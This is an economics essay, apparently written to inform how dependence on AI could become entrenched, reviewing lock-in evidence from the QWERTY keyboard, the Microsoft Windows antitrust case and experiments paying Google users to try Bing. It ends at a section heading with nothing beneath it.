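# Network effects and platform lock-in as evidence for how AI dependence could entrench

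## What lock-in is and how it can be told from preference

Lock-in is a state in which users stay with a product they would leave if leaving were free. Economists began studying it seriously in the 1980s, with typewriters and railways among their early examples. The cost of changing supplier has also featured in well-known antitrust cases, including those against IBM, Kodak and Microsoft. People and firms adopt AI systems because they find them useful, much as they adopted operating systems, search engines, social networks and cloud services, which many users later found hard to leave. Whether dependence on AI could become entrenched in the same way depends on why those users stayed. The fact that they stayed is not enough to show lock-in, because people also stay with products they like.

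*Provider dependence* is difficulty in leaving one supplier for another that does the same job. *Technology dependence* is difficulty in doing without the technology at all, whoever supplies it. A household that can change its electricity company with a phone call has almost no provider dependence, but it would struggle to live without electricity. Someone whose printer accepts only its maker's cartridges depends on that maker, but if she prints six pages a year, she could easily give up printing. A law that made cartridges interchangeable would help her, but no law about changing suppliers would help the household in a power cut.

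Users often stay with a product because of *switching costs*, which are the money, time, data or skill they would lose, or the risk they would take on, by moving to another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives examples such as the trouble of closing one bank account and opening another, or the hours it takes to learn a new software package. Airlines create switching costs deliberately by awarding points to travellers who keep flying with them.

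Other people can also keep a user on a product. A product has a *direct network effect* if it is worth more to each user when more people use it, as a telephone is. An *indirect network effect* works through complementary products, as when more owners of a games console attract more games, which attract more owners. *Data feedback* can look similar from outside, but it works by using data from users to improve the product. The improvement may reach everyone, as when a map app uses reports from drivers' phones to steer other drivers around a traffic jam, or only the person who supplied the data, as when a phone's keyboard learns how its owner spells her cousins' names.

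People sometimes stay with a product even when little stops them from leaving. The *default effect* is the tendency to keep an option that someone else has set, even when changing it is easy. For example, many people keep the ringtone their phone came with.

Multihoming, interoperability and portability can all loosen lock-in. *Multihoming* is using two or more competing products at the same time. Farrell and Klemperer recount an early American example in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006). The Bell telephone company refused to connect its lines to those of independent local companies, so some customers subscribed to both. Connecting the lines would have given the networks *interoperability*, the ability of competing products to work with each other, which lets a user leave one and still reach its users or functions. *Portability* is the ability to take one's data or identity to another provider,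 as when a mobile customer keeps her number after changing networks.

*Entrenchment* is dependence that lasts and grows harder to reverse with time. It can affect either kind of dependence. For example, as a firm's files pile up in one company's format, moving them gets harder each year. Similarly, if a town's shops stop taking cash because nearly everyone pays by card, the few people who preferred cash then need a card too.

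### A model of leaving

Suppose that a product's value to a user is its quality plus *b* times the share of people who use it, and that switching to another product subtracts *s* from the value of the new one. The number *b* is how much the presence of other users matters. Suppose also that everyone starts on messaging service A, which has quality 10, and that a newer rival, B, has quality 14, with *b* = 20 and *s* = 2.

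Each user on platform A gets 10 from the service and 20 from being able to reach the other users, for a total of 30. Platform B has a better service, worth 14, but someone who moves there alone has nobody to write to and loses 2 by switching, so she ends up with 14 + 0 − 2 = 12. If everyone moved together, each would get 14 + 20 − 2 = 32, which is 2 more than on A. Users therefore stay on A, even though each would prefer that everyone moved to B.

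The values of staying and moving change as others move. When a share *x* has moved, staying is worth 10 + 20(1 − *x*) and moving is worth 14 + 20*x* − 2. These are equal at *x* = 0.45, so moving is better once more than 45% have moved.

| Share already on B | Value of staying on A | Value of moving to B, less the cost of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 12 |
| 25% | 25 | 17 |
| 45% | 21 | 21 |
| 75% | 15 | 27 |
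| Nearly 100% | about 10 | about 32 |

With qualities *q*A and *q*B, the threshold is 1/2 − (*q*B − *q*A − *s*)/2*b*. Cutting the switching cost *s* from 2 to 0 in this example lowers the threshold only from 45% to 40%, which doesn't help a lone user when nobody else has moved. Switching costs may matter more before one product has taken the market. Most economists who model switching costs leave out network effects, and most who model network effects assume that nobody can switch. Chen, who combines the two, finds that removing switching costs may substantially reduce the likelihood that the market tips to a single product.

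If *b* is 0, the same user compares 10 with 14 − 2 = 12 and leaves at once, whatever other users do. She would stay only if *s* were above 4. Newcomers would still pick B in that case, because they have no files or habits to abandon, and their choice would show that switching costs were keeping her on A. Under the strong network effect, newcomers pick A as well, because 30 is more than 14. Interoperability has much the same result as setting *b* to 0. If users of A and B can write to each other, both services offer the full network benefit of 20, and a lone mover compares 30 with 32.

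Measuring technology dependence requires a different comparison, between having a messaging service and having none. The user with *b* = 0 can switch easily from A to B, but if life without either is worth 1 to her, she still loses 13 of her 14 when both close.

The model leaves out that real users care about particular people rather than a percentage of the population, so a family or an office can sometimes move together. It also leaves out expectations, which Klemperer stresses can be self-fulfilling. Users will all leave if each expects the others to leave, and they will all stay with a worse product if each expects the others to stay.

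### Low prices first, higher prices later

Firms compete early for customers they know will be hard to move. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) analysed a market with two firms and two periods, and Farrell and Klemperer give a simpler version. Two identical firms sell a product that costs them, say, 10 per unit to supply in each period. A customer needs one unit per period and would lose 3 by changing supplier. Neither firm can commit in the first period to the price it will charge in the second.

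In the second period, the rival will go as low as its cost of 10, but a customer who switches also bears the switching cost of 3, so her current supplier can charge just under 13 and keep her. Winning a customer in the first period is therefore worth 3 in later profit. Both firms know this, so they undercut each other until the first-period price reaches 7. The customer pays 20 in total, the same as if switching were free. More generally, if the firms' costs are *c*1 in the first period and *c*2 in the second, and the switching cost is *s*, the prices are *c*1 − *s* and then *c*2 + *s*.

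The customer is locked in during the second period, but this does not leave her poorer. Farrell and Klemperer add that the opening price, though below cost, is not predatory, and that in this version it makes no difference whether she expects the price increase.

The favourable result no longer holds under more realistic assumptions. Buyers who can vary how much they buy will take too much while the price is low and too little afterwards. Klemperer's example is the cheap printer with expensive ink, which leads people to buy a better machine than they need and then use it too little. If a firm has to charge old and new customers the same price, having many captive customers makes it prefer to keep that price high. An entrant can then undercut it to win people who have not yet chosen, though winning the captive customers remains hard. Klemperer reports that switching costs raise profits and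 lower welfare in most theoretical models, but concedes that there was little convincing empirical evidence on this when he wrote.

A price rise after customers have settled in suggests that they are not switching, but it does not show why. *Procrastination Markets*, a 2021 paper, describes consumers who sign up with a firm and then keep putting off switching to a better offer. Like locked-in customers, they put little downward pressure on the prices they pay. A low opening price is no more conclusive, since the seller's costs may be falling.

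### The keyboard dispute

Even a century of market dominance does not show whether a product's users are locked in. Economists have debated whether users of the QWERTY keyboard are locked in since the economic historian Paul David published *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

In David's account, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at the QWERTY layout by trial and error, rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that the typebars would clash less often. Remington began to manufacture the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon eliminated typebars, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

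David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. David named three conditions behind the outcome, which were parts that have to fit one another, a system that becomes cheaper to use as more people adopt it, and investments that are hard to undo. He called such a process *path-dependent*, meaning that remote events, including accidents, can strongly influence its outcome. He went further and wrote that competition had driven the industry prematurely into "the wrong system".

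Brian Arthur modelled lock-in mathematically. His working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. One side gets ahead by chance, everyone adopts it, and after that no small inducement will get an individual driver to change. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), considers two technologies, A and B, that improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive in random order, half of them inclined to A and half to B. The economic historian Douglas Puffert works through a numerical example in his encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. Each adopter values her favourite at 2 more than the other, and every ten earlier adoptions add 1 to a technology's value. Once A leads by more than twenty adoptions, even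 people inclined to B choose A, so B gains no more users.

Neither technology is better for everyone in that case. In Arthur's second example, adopters settle on the technology that ends up worth less. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Each adopter compares the current values and takes A. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those adopters had chosen it.

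*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the evidence for David's claim that typists had been locked in to an inferior keyboard. The better keyboard, in David's account, was the one patented in the 1930s by August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis searched several libraries for the Navy report before getting a copy from a Dvorak society.

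*Typing Errors* (1996), an article by Liebowitz and Margolis in the magazine Reason, describes a Navy experiment on the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 words a minute to 56, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY improved by 28 percent. But the Navy's researchers measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert, and according to a later researcher, Earle Strong, he conducted the experiment himself.

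Strong ran a more careful trial in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, a US federal agency. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they needed well over 25 days of four hours each to regain their old speed. He then gave them more practice alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. The trial was small, but it tested what an employer would need to know, and most of the other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis collected found that Dvorak's advantage was a few percent or nothing. Puffert, who is more sympathetic to David, cites a higher figure, about 10 percent, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

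Liebowitz and Margolis also argue from theory that the owner of a technology that will be better in the long run can sell it below cost at the start and recover the money later, so a farsighted seller of B in Arthur's second example would not let A win. They accept that history matters and that people regret choices in hindsight, but they doubt that a mistake will last when people can see it and could profitably correct it. Puffert replies that adopters of a new technology seldom have such foresight, which is why the early sequence matters. Klemperer similarly finds it hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for a keyboard that nobody had yet invented.

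The two sides of the debate over QWERTY's origins were partly arguing about different things. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on rival machines also won speed contests, which refutes the popular story that a single contest in 1888 made QWERTY the standard. But David's explanation rested on the supply of typing lessons. Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed only that rival manufacturers could have offered training, not that they did. The claim that retraining today's typists would not be worth the cost appears to stand.

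Farrell and Klemperer also use beginners, who have nothing to unlearn, to put a lower bound on the value of sharing a keyboard layout. If typists type for a fifth of their working time and QWERTY slows them by 5 percent, a beginner who learns it anyway gives up about 1 percent of her earnings, so sharing everyone else's layout must be worth at least that much to her. This inference depends on QWERTY being slower. If it is as good as Dvorak, beginners are simply choosing a good keyboard, and QWERTY's market share looks the same in both cases.

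Laboratory experiments have not settled the question either. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, quotes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of people persisting with an inferior product. That is evidence against the idea that such lock-in is inevitable, but it is weaker where people have years of practice or stored work to lose, since those conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Galbraith and Kay, in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025), were still disputing David's account forty years after he gave it.

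### Tests that market share cannot replace

Other kinds of evidence can distinguish lock-in from preference better than market share can. The tests below compare one supplier with another. For dependence on a technology, the comparison is between using it and going without it, and the nearest equivalent to these tests is an outage or a ban.

One test for lock-in is whether users stay with a product when a better one appears. This requires a measure of "better" that does not come from sales, and the keyboard dispute persisted because there was no reliable one. Comparing newcomers with established users also helps. If newcomers take the new product while established users keep the old one, the likely reason is individual switching costs. If newcomers also choose the old product, either it is better or they are choosing it because others use it, and the test alone cannot show which.

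Users may also stay with a product because they have never tried the alternative and guess wrongly about it. Researchers can pay people to use a rival product for a while and then let them choose, as experiments with search engines have done. Someone who goes back has shown a preference for the old product, while someone who stays with the new one probably had no considered preference for the old. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a user incurs once and which leave her able to use either product, from transaction costs, such as returning rented equipment, which she incurs again if she goes back. If the trial involved only learning, her choice is fairly good evidence of her preference. If it involved a transaction cost, or if inertia is at work, either may be keeping her with the new product whether or not she prefers it, as it kept her with the old.

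The amount people would pay to move, or accept as compensation for moving, measures the barrier to switching. The user in the model would demand 18 to leave A while everyone else stayed, but would pay up to 2 for everyone to leave together. Someone who merely liked A would want compensation in both cases. Experimenters have put both questions to users of social networks. Estimates based only on purchases are harder to interpret. Farrell and Klemperer report a study by Shum of American breakfast cereal, in which households behaved as if changing brand cost them $3.43, more than the price of any box on sale. Nothing stops a shopper from choosing a different box, so some of that $3.43 must reflect habit or taste, but the method counts all of it as a switching cost.

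The best evidence for telling lock-in from preference is what people do when a barrier to change disappears. Personal computers removed the hardware barrier to changing keyboard layouts. The Apple IIc of the 1980s, for example, had a switch that converted its keyboard to Dvorak. Few computer users ever adopted the layout, so hardware was not what kept them from changing. They may have been unwilling to retrain, or they may have seen nothing to gain.

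Britain's railways are a clearer case. Until the middle of the twentieth century, they hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, most of which belonged to collieries and other private owners. Puffert cites research by Scott, who estimated that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But no railway found it profitable to make the change alone, because the savings would have been small until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone, and regulations protected the owners. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the old wagons were soon replaced. They had not lasted on their merits. But nationalisation changed the ownership, the rules and the coordination problem all at once, so it is hard to say which of these had done most to keep the wagons in use.

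## Windows: how applications kept users on one operating system

Lock-in to Windows is better documented than lock-in to typewriter keyboards or coal wagons. In 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft for unlawfully protecting a monopoly, and Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia heard the evidence in a 76-day trial. His *Findings of Fact*, signed in November 1999, explain why PC users stayed with Windows.

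Users had chosen Microsoft freely. An operating system is the software that controls a computer's hardware and supports its other programs, called applications. Microsoft released MS-DOS in 1981, and it became the leading operating system for PCs with Intel-compatible processors after IBM chose to install it on its first PCs. Windows began in 1985 as a layer on top of MS-DOS that let people click on icons instead of typing commands. Windows 95 sold better than any earlier version. By the time of its antitrust trial, Microsoft had held more than 90 percent of the market for Intel-compatible PC operating systems in every year for a decade, and its share had recently reached at least 95 percent. Including Apple's computers, its share would still have been well above 80 percent.

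### The applications barrier

The Cato Institute's *Microsoft's Applications Barrier to Entry*, a critique of the ruling, points out that even a dominant producer will lose customers to new entrants if it raises its price, unless something keeps those entrants out. Jackson found that applications kept them out, and called this obstacle the *applications barrier to entry*.

People buy an operating system for the programs it runs. Jackson noted that they also want kinds of program they may need later, an alternative if one program disappoints them, and prompt new versions of their favourites. Developers spend most of their money before they sell the first copy, and further copies cost them very little, so they want as many buyers as possible. But an application relies on ready-made functions in the operating system, such as one that draws a box on the screen, and reaches them through *application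 programming interfaces*, or APIs, which differ between systems. To sell the same program on a second system, a developer has to adapt, or "port", it, which is slow and expensive.

Developers therefore wrote for Windows first because it had the most users, and users chose Windows because it had the most applications.

An example with invented figures shows how a smaller operating system gets stuck. Suppose that porting a program costs $2 million, that each copy earns $40, and that one user in ten buys a program of that kind. On a system with 750,000 users, the first such program earns $3 million, which more than covers the cost of porting it. A second developer who expects to take half of those sales would earn only $1.5 million, so would not port a program. On a system with 100 million users, sales would total $400 million, enough to cover the costs of 200 competing programs. Jackson described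 the same pattern. A new system can attract a first program in each major category, because its developer will have no competition there, but after that the system is likely to stall. To grow again, it would need many developers to port programs at once, and each waits for the others. Jackson concluded that the system's owner could not solve this by paying developers, because the payments would far exceed the return.

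His figures for the systems on sale in the 1990s fit this account.

| System | Applications | Users | Position in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Over 70,000 | At least 95% of Intel-compatible PCs | Dominant |
| Mac OS | Over 12,000 | Too few to take Microsoft below 80%, even if counted | Ran only on Apple's own, dearer computers |
| OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 at its peak | 10% of Intel-compatible PCs at its peak | Sold mainly to banks |
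| BeOS | About 1,000 | About 750,000 | Nearly always installed beside Windows |

IBM launched OS/2 Warp in late 1994. It spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers and copying part of the Windows APIs so that Windows programs would also run on OS/2. The copying failed because Windows had thousands of APIs and Microsoft kept adding more. In 1996 IBM stopped trying to win developers over, having decided that the applications barrier prevented it from competing. In 1995, when it still had hopes for OS/2, IBM had estimated that its own PC business would lose between 70 and 90 percent of its sales volume if it did not install Windows 95. That estimate is stronger evidence than IBM's 1996 conclusion, since a firm whose product has failed has some reason to blame the market.

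Microsoft did not face the same barrier when it replaced its own system, because each new version of Windows could run programs written for earlier ones.

### Netscape, Java and the court case

*Middleware* is software that runs on top of an operating system and offers developers its own APIs. If a program relied only on middleware, it would run on any system that had the middleware, and users could choose their operating system on quality and price. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, was middleware. It came out in December 1994, and Netscape adapted it to more than fifteen operating systems. Navigator could spread without displacing Windows because people could install it on the Windows PCs they already had. From 1995, Netscape also distributed Navigator with Java, which Sun Microsystems had designed so that developers could "write once, run anywhere".

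Bill Gates warned Microsoft's executives in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". The danger was not immediate, since even a few years later Navigator and Java together offered fewer than a thousand APIs, compared with nearly ten thousand in Windows 98.

Microsoft improved its browser, Internet Explorer, and gave it away. It also used Windows licences to stop PC makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon or promoting rival browsers when a new machine first started up. Its engineers put browser code in the same files as code Windows needed, so that deleting those files would cripple the computer. AOL, a large internet access provider, agreed to supply no more than 15 percent of its subscribers with another browser in return for a place on the Windows desktop. Microsoft also misled Java developers into writing programs that would run only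 on Windows, and pressed Intel to stop helping Sun.

In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, but saw nothing unlawful in giving a browser away. It reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, sent back to the lower court the claim that the company had illegally tied its browser to Windows, and set aside Judge Jackson's order to break up the company. The court ordered that a different judge take over the case because Jackson had given secret interviews to journalists, though it found no evidence of actual bias.

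No one knows whether Navigator and Java would have broken the barrier. Judge Jackson found too little evidence that they would have brought real competition by 1999. The Court of Appeals held that the government did not have to prove that they would have, because shutting out young rivals was reasonably capable of helping to preserve a monopoly.

The remedy was modest. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), to which Microsoft consented, barred the company from retaliating against PC makers that shipped rival middleware or a second operating system. Microsoft also had to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used, and a three-person technical committee helped monitor its compliance. The US Department of Justice explained in *Justice Department Tells Court That Microsoft Settlement* (2007) that the aim was never to end the Windows monopoly, because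 no court had found that Microsoft acquired it unlawfully.

When the antitrust judgment against Microsoft expired in 2011, the US Department of Justice credited it with increasing competition among browsers and media players and helping to create the conditions for cloud services and mobile devices (*Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12*, 2011). But the department was assessing its own work, and Windows still ran on about 90 percent of PCs.

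### The web, the phone and Windows Phone

Jackson had foreseen how the barrier might weaken, though he thought it would take years. Faster connections would let people use programs that ran on a website's computers, from any machine with a browser. Email, calendars and much office work later moved to the browser, and someone who did most of her work there no longer gave up much by buying a Mac.

Smartphones weakened the barrier further. People could buy a smartphone and keep their PC, so Apple and Google could attract users and developers without persuading anyone to abandon Windows. In March 2017, the web analytics firm StatCounter recorded more internet use on Google's Android than on Windows for the first time.

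Microsoft later faced the barrier as a new entrant when it launched Windows Phone in late 2010. Developers had already written hundreds of thousands of apps for the iPhone and Android. Nokia adopted the system in 2011, and Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 for about $7 billion, then wrote off $7.6 billion on it the following year. Windows Phone's worldwide share never rose far above 3 percent. In 2017 Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, said that the company had paid developers and even written apps for them, but that the system had too few users for most companies to invest.

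By 2014 Windows Phone had more than 300,000 apps, over four times the 70,000 that had protected Windows in 1999. But it had no official Snapchat app, and Google had blocked a YouTube app that Microsoft built. At the appeal, Microsoft had argued that a system did not need 70,000 applications to compete, since each consumer uses only a few. The Windows Phone case suggests that this was partly right. The total mattered less than having the particular apps people expected, but a small system could not count on getting those.

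Windows Phone had other problems besides a lack of apps. Microsoft entered the market late, and for several years it charged phone makers for its software while Google gave Android away. Owners of the first Windows Phones could not upgrade them to the next major version in 2012.

### Munich and Schleswig-Holstein

Public offices kept many programs that ran only on Windows, so the barrier remained stronger there. Munich's city council voted in 2003 to move its computers to Linux, an *open-source* operating system, whose code anyone may use and change. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, had visited the mayor to argue against the move. The city finished the project a decade later, with nearly 15,000 computers running its own version of Linux. It reported saving more than €10 million compared with staying on Microsoft's products. Hewlett-Packard's study for Microsoft put the cost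 of the Linux project far above that of staying, but the city disputed this.

In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at a cost of about €50 million for some 29,000 computers. Staff had complained about the software and about exchanging documents with other authorities, and some specialist programs had never run on Linux. The applications barrier would predict those problems. But the city's consultants also blamed the way it organised its IT, and a new mayor had criticised Linux from the start. In 2020 a new governing coalition promised to prefer open-source software where possible, but did not order another general move away from Windows.

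In a larger effort, Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, is moving its whole administration, with 60,000 computers, to open-source systems, as Niemeyer (2026) reported in *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*. Dirk Schrödter, who heads the State Chancellery, says the reason is independence. In late 2025 his department expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, against about €9 million in one-off costs in 2026.

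The state changed its email and office software first. Its new programs, LibreOffice and Thunderbird, run on both Windows and Linux, so employees can learn them before they change operating system and keep using them afterwards. In September 2026, heise online (2026) reported that the State Chancellery ran largely on Linux and that more than 200 employees had moved. The Chancellery is going first, and offices with more specialist software will probably be harder to move. In October, ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported that 49 percent of state employees viewed the open-source switch positively. That is a respectable share for a change few of them asked for, but the kind of discontent that hurt Munich's project is still possible.

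Other German states are following. Neighbouring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans to move more than 50,000 employees to open-source systems, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026). Hamburg wanted to leave Microsoft in 2020 and is now trying again, as Mehammer (2026) reported in *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft*.

### Quality, price or the barrier

A rival explanation is that people stayed with Windows because it was good and cheap. The licence was a small part of the price of a PC, and Microsoft spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year persuading developers to write for Windows. Liebowitz and Margolis, critics of the QWERTY story, compared software sales with magazine reviews and found that Microsoft's Excel and Word overtook the popular Lotus 1-2-3 and WordPerfect after reviewers began rating the Microsoft programs higher. This is good evidence that users will leave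 a popular application, but they can do so without replacing all their other programs. David Evans, an economist who worked for Microsoft on the case, called Jackson's findings "a long document laced with strong opinions" in *All the Facts That Fit*.

The evidence on price is mixed. Jackson described a 1997 internal study in which Microsoft considered charging $49 for the upgrade to Windows 98 but identified $89 as the price that would bring in the most revenue. Microsoft charged $89. It also set the price of Windows 98 without considering what rival systems cost, which a firm worried about losing customers would be unlikely to do. But Jackson could not establish whether Microsoft was charging the full monopoly price. He noted that a low price could be a way to attract more users and strengthen the barrier.

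The Court of Appeals accepted that Windows may have first won its position through quality or foresight. It held that the barrier then protected whichever system was dominant, "irrespective of quality", and so could keep out even a better rival. This seems the most reasonable reading, but it does not show that most users were unhappy. Windows kept its large share of PCs for years after the web had made many programs independent of it, perhaps because users liked it, because it came with the computer, or because they still needed one or two programs that ran only on Windows.

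The barrier protecting Windows depended on applications being tied to one operating system. Web programs and middleware weaken it by making applications less dependent on any one system. The barrier also depended on people running only one system. BeOS survived beside Windows because people could use both, and the iPhone and Android grew beside the PC for the same reason. Windows Phone could not grow this way because most people carry only one phone. Add-ons for AI systems, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store, could create a similar barrier only if they were hard to move to another assistant and most people used just one assistant.

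## Google Search: defaults, habit and user data

People who leave Google Search give up very little. They keep no files in it, own no programs that need it, and can switch to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, without persuading their friends to switch too. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, argued in 2012 that competition was "only a click away". Yet in 2024 StatCounter put Google's share of web searches worldwide at about 90 percent, similar to the share of PCs that Windows once held. Either nearly everyone prefers Google, or a market can stay with one supplier even when leaving is easy.

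### What the court found in 2024

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law by using exclusive distribution agreements to maintain monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* on the final judgment later restated this ruling.

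Under these agreements, Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile carriers made Google the default search engine on their browsers and phones in return for a share of the advertising revenue. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Mehta found that about half of all US searches went through browsers and search boxes that the agreements covered, and that another fifth came from copies of Chrome, Google's browser, that people had downloaded themselves.

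Mehta had some evidence that defaults change what people use. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80 percent of searches. That figure probably overstates the effect, because Edge users may like Microsoft more than most people do. Stronger evidence came from Google's own forecast that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its searches on iPhones and iPads if Apple replaced it as the default. Google's payments to Apple reflected that expected loss.

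Search engines also use data from their users to improve results. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 13 months of its user data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. In Mehta's account, defaults bring in queries, queries improve the results, and better results earn advertising money that pays for more default contracts. But he also called Google the best search engine in the industry, so the ruling left open how much market share Google would keep without the contracts.

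### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this by paying people to leave Google and tracking what they did after the payments ended. In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Participants used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop. Of the 2,354 who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, 1,461 met the conditions for the final analysis, which included keeping the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them had been using Google.

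The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. A control group saw irrelevant instructions about bookmarks. People in the active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then received step-by-step help setting it. The default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to change back. The switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make the same choice as the active-choice group.

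| Group of Google users | Bing's share of searches while payments lasted | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No payment | 1% |
| Active choice | No payment | 2.5% in the final week |
| Default change | 73% over two days | 40% after four weeks |
| Switch bonus | 60% over two weeks | 22% in the final week |

These shares include people who turned the money down. Almost everyone in the active-choice group kept Google when switching took no effort and nobody could overlook the question, so by the usual definition they were not locked in.

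But most of them were rejecting a product they hardly knew. Of the people who switched to Bing for $10, a third kept it when they chose again two weeks later. They differed from the active-choice group only in having used Bing. Their ratings of Bing's overall quality relative to Google's had risen, closing about a third of the original gap. When the researchers asked people in the bonus group why they had stayed with Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

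Someone who finds Bing better than expected has corrected a mistake, but someone who has merely got used to it in two weeks may have preferred Google only because they were used to that. Allcott and colleagues count both changes as a rise in Bing's value to the user. They find that their predictions of market share barely depend on which explanation is right, though the experiment can't fully separate habit from preference.

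Inattention is clearer in the default-change group. These people had been paid for only two days, but a month later more of them were still using Bing than in the group that was paid for two weeks and then had to choose again. In the exit survey, 42 percent of those who had kept Bing said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they wanted to keep it.

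The payments also measured how strongly people preferred Google. During the two weeks, a payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent, $10 raised it to 64 percent, and $25 raised it to only 74 percent. Many people were nearly indifferent between the two search engines, but a sizeable minority strongly preferred Google.

By contrast, when Bing users had to make an active choice, Google's share of their searches rose from 3.8 to 18 percent. Paying them to use Google for two weeks made no further difference, apparently because they already knew it. The sample included only 65 Bing users.

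### Separating inattention, mistaken beliefs and taste

To separate the reasons for staying, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of the choice. Among Chrome users, whose default is Google, Bing's share is

(1 − *φ*) × *S*(*g* − *c*).

Here *φ* is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default. The number *g* is how much better Bing seems than Google, which is negative for most people, and *c* is the cost of switching, spread over the time the user benefits. *S* is the fraction of attentive people whose personal taste for Bing is strong enough, given *g* and *c*, for them to switch.

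Comparing the active-choice group with the control group gives the switching cost, because only the first group could switch without effort. Comparing the bonus group after its payments ended with the active-choice group shows how much experience changed *g*. The default-change and bonus groups had both tried Bing, but only the bonus group had to choose again, so the difference between them mostly measures inattention. The active-choice group alone could not have measured inattention, because an inattentive Google user who prefers Google would stay with it when asked to choose.

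The estimated switching cost is effectively zero, at 0.4 cents per two weeks. About 34 percent of people never reconsider their default. Before trying Bing, a typical Chrome user would want to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and this falls to $2.99 afterwards. The 21-cent fall is enough to change many people's choice because so many are close to indifferent between Bing and Google.

Even with a switching cost near zero, the default has a large effect in this model. If every Chrome user knew both Google and Bing well and paid attention, 18 percent would choose Bing. With Google as the default, 34 percent of users never consider an alternative, so Bing gets about 0.66 × 18, or 12 percent. With Bing as the default, it gets the same 12 percent plus the 34 percent who never consider an alternative, or 46 percent. Users' tastes and knowledge are the same in both cases. Bing's actual share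 on Chrome is about 1 percent, because most Chrome users have never learned what it is like.

The researchers then estimated what various changes would do to the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share | Effect on users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Full attention, correct beliefs, free switching | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
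| Bing as the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

Google would therefore keep about three-quarters of the market even if people were fully informed and attentive, so most of its position on desktop computers seems to reflect users' preferences. Google would still lose 13 percentage points, however, and Bing's share would more than double.

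Almost all of the $5.92 gain would go to Edge users, who would be better off by $41.73 each. Some of them prefer Google but have never changed the default. Defaults favor whichever search engine holds them, and here they most harm people who have ended up with the smaller one. Making Bing the default everywhere would cause a large loss for the same reason, since inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with Bing.

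These results are for computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. Paid survey participants may also respond more readily to a dollar than other people would. The researchers disclose ties to both Google and Microsoft, though the results don't entirely favor either company. Microsoft supplied Bing's search logs, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

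### Choice screens outside the laboratory

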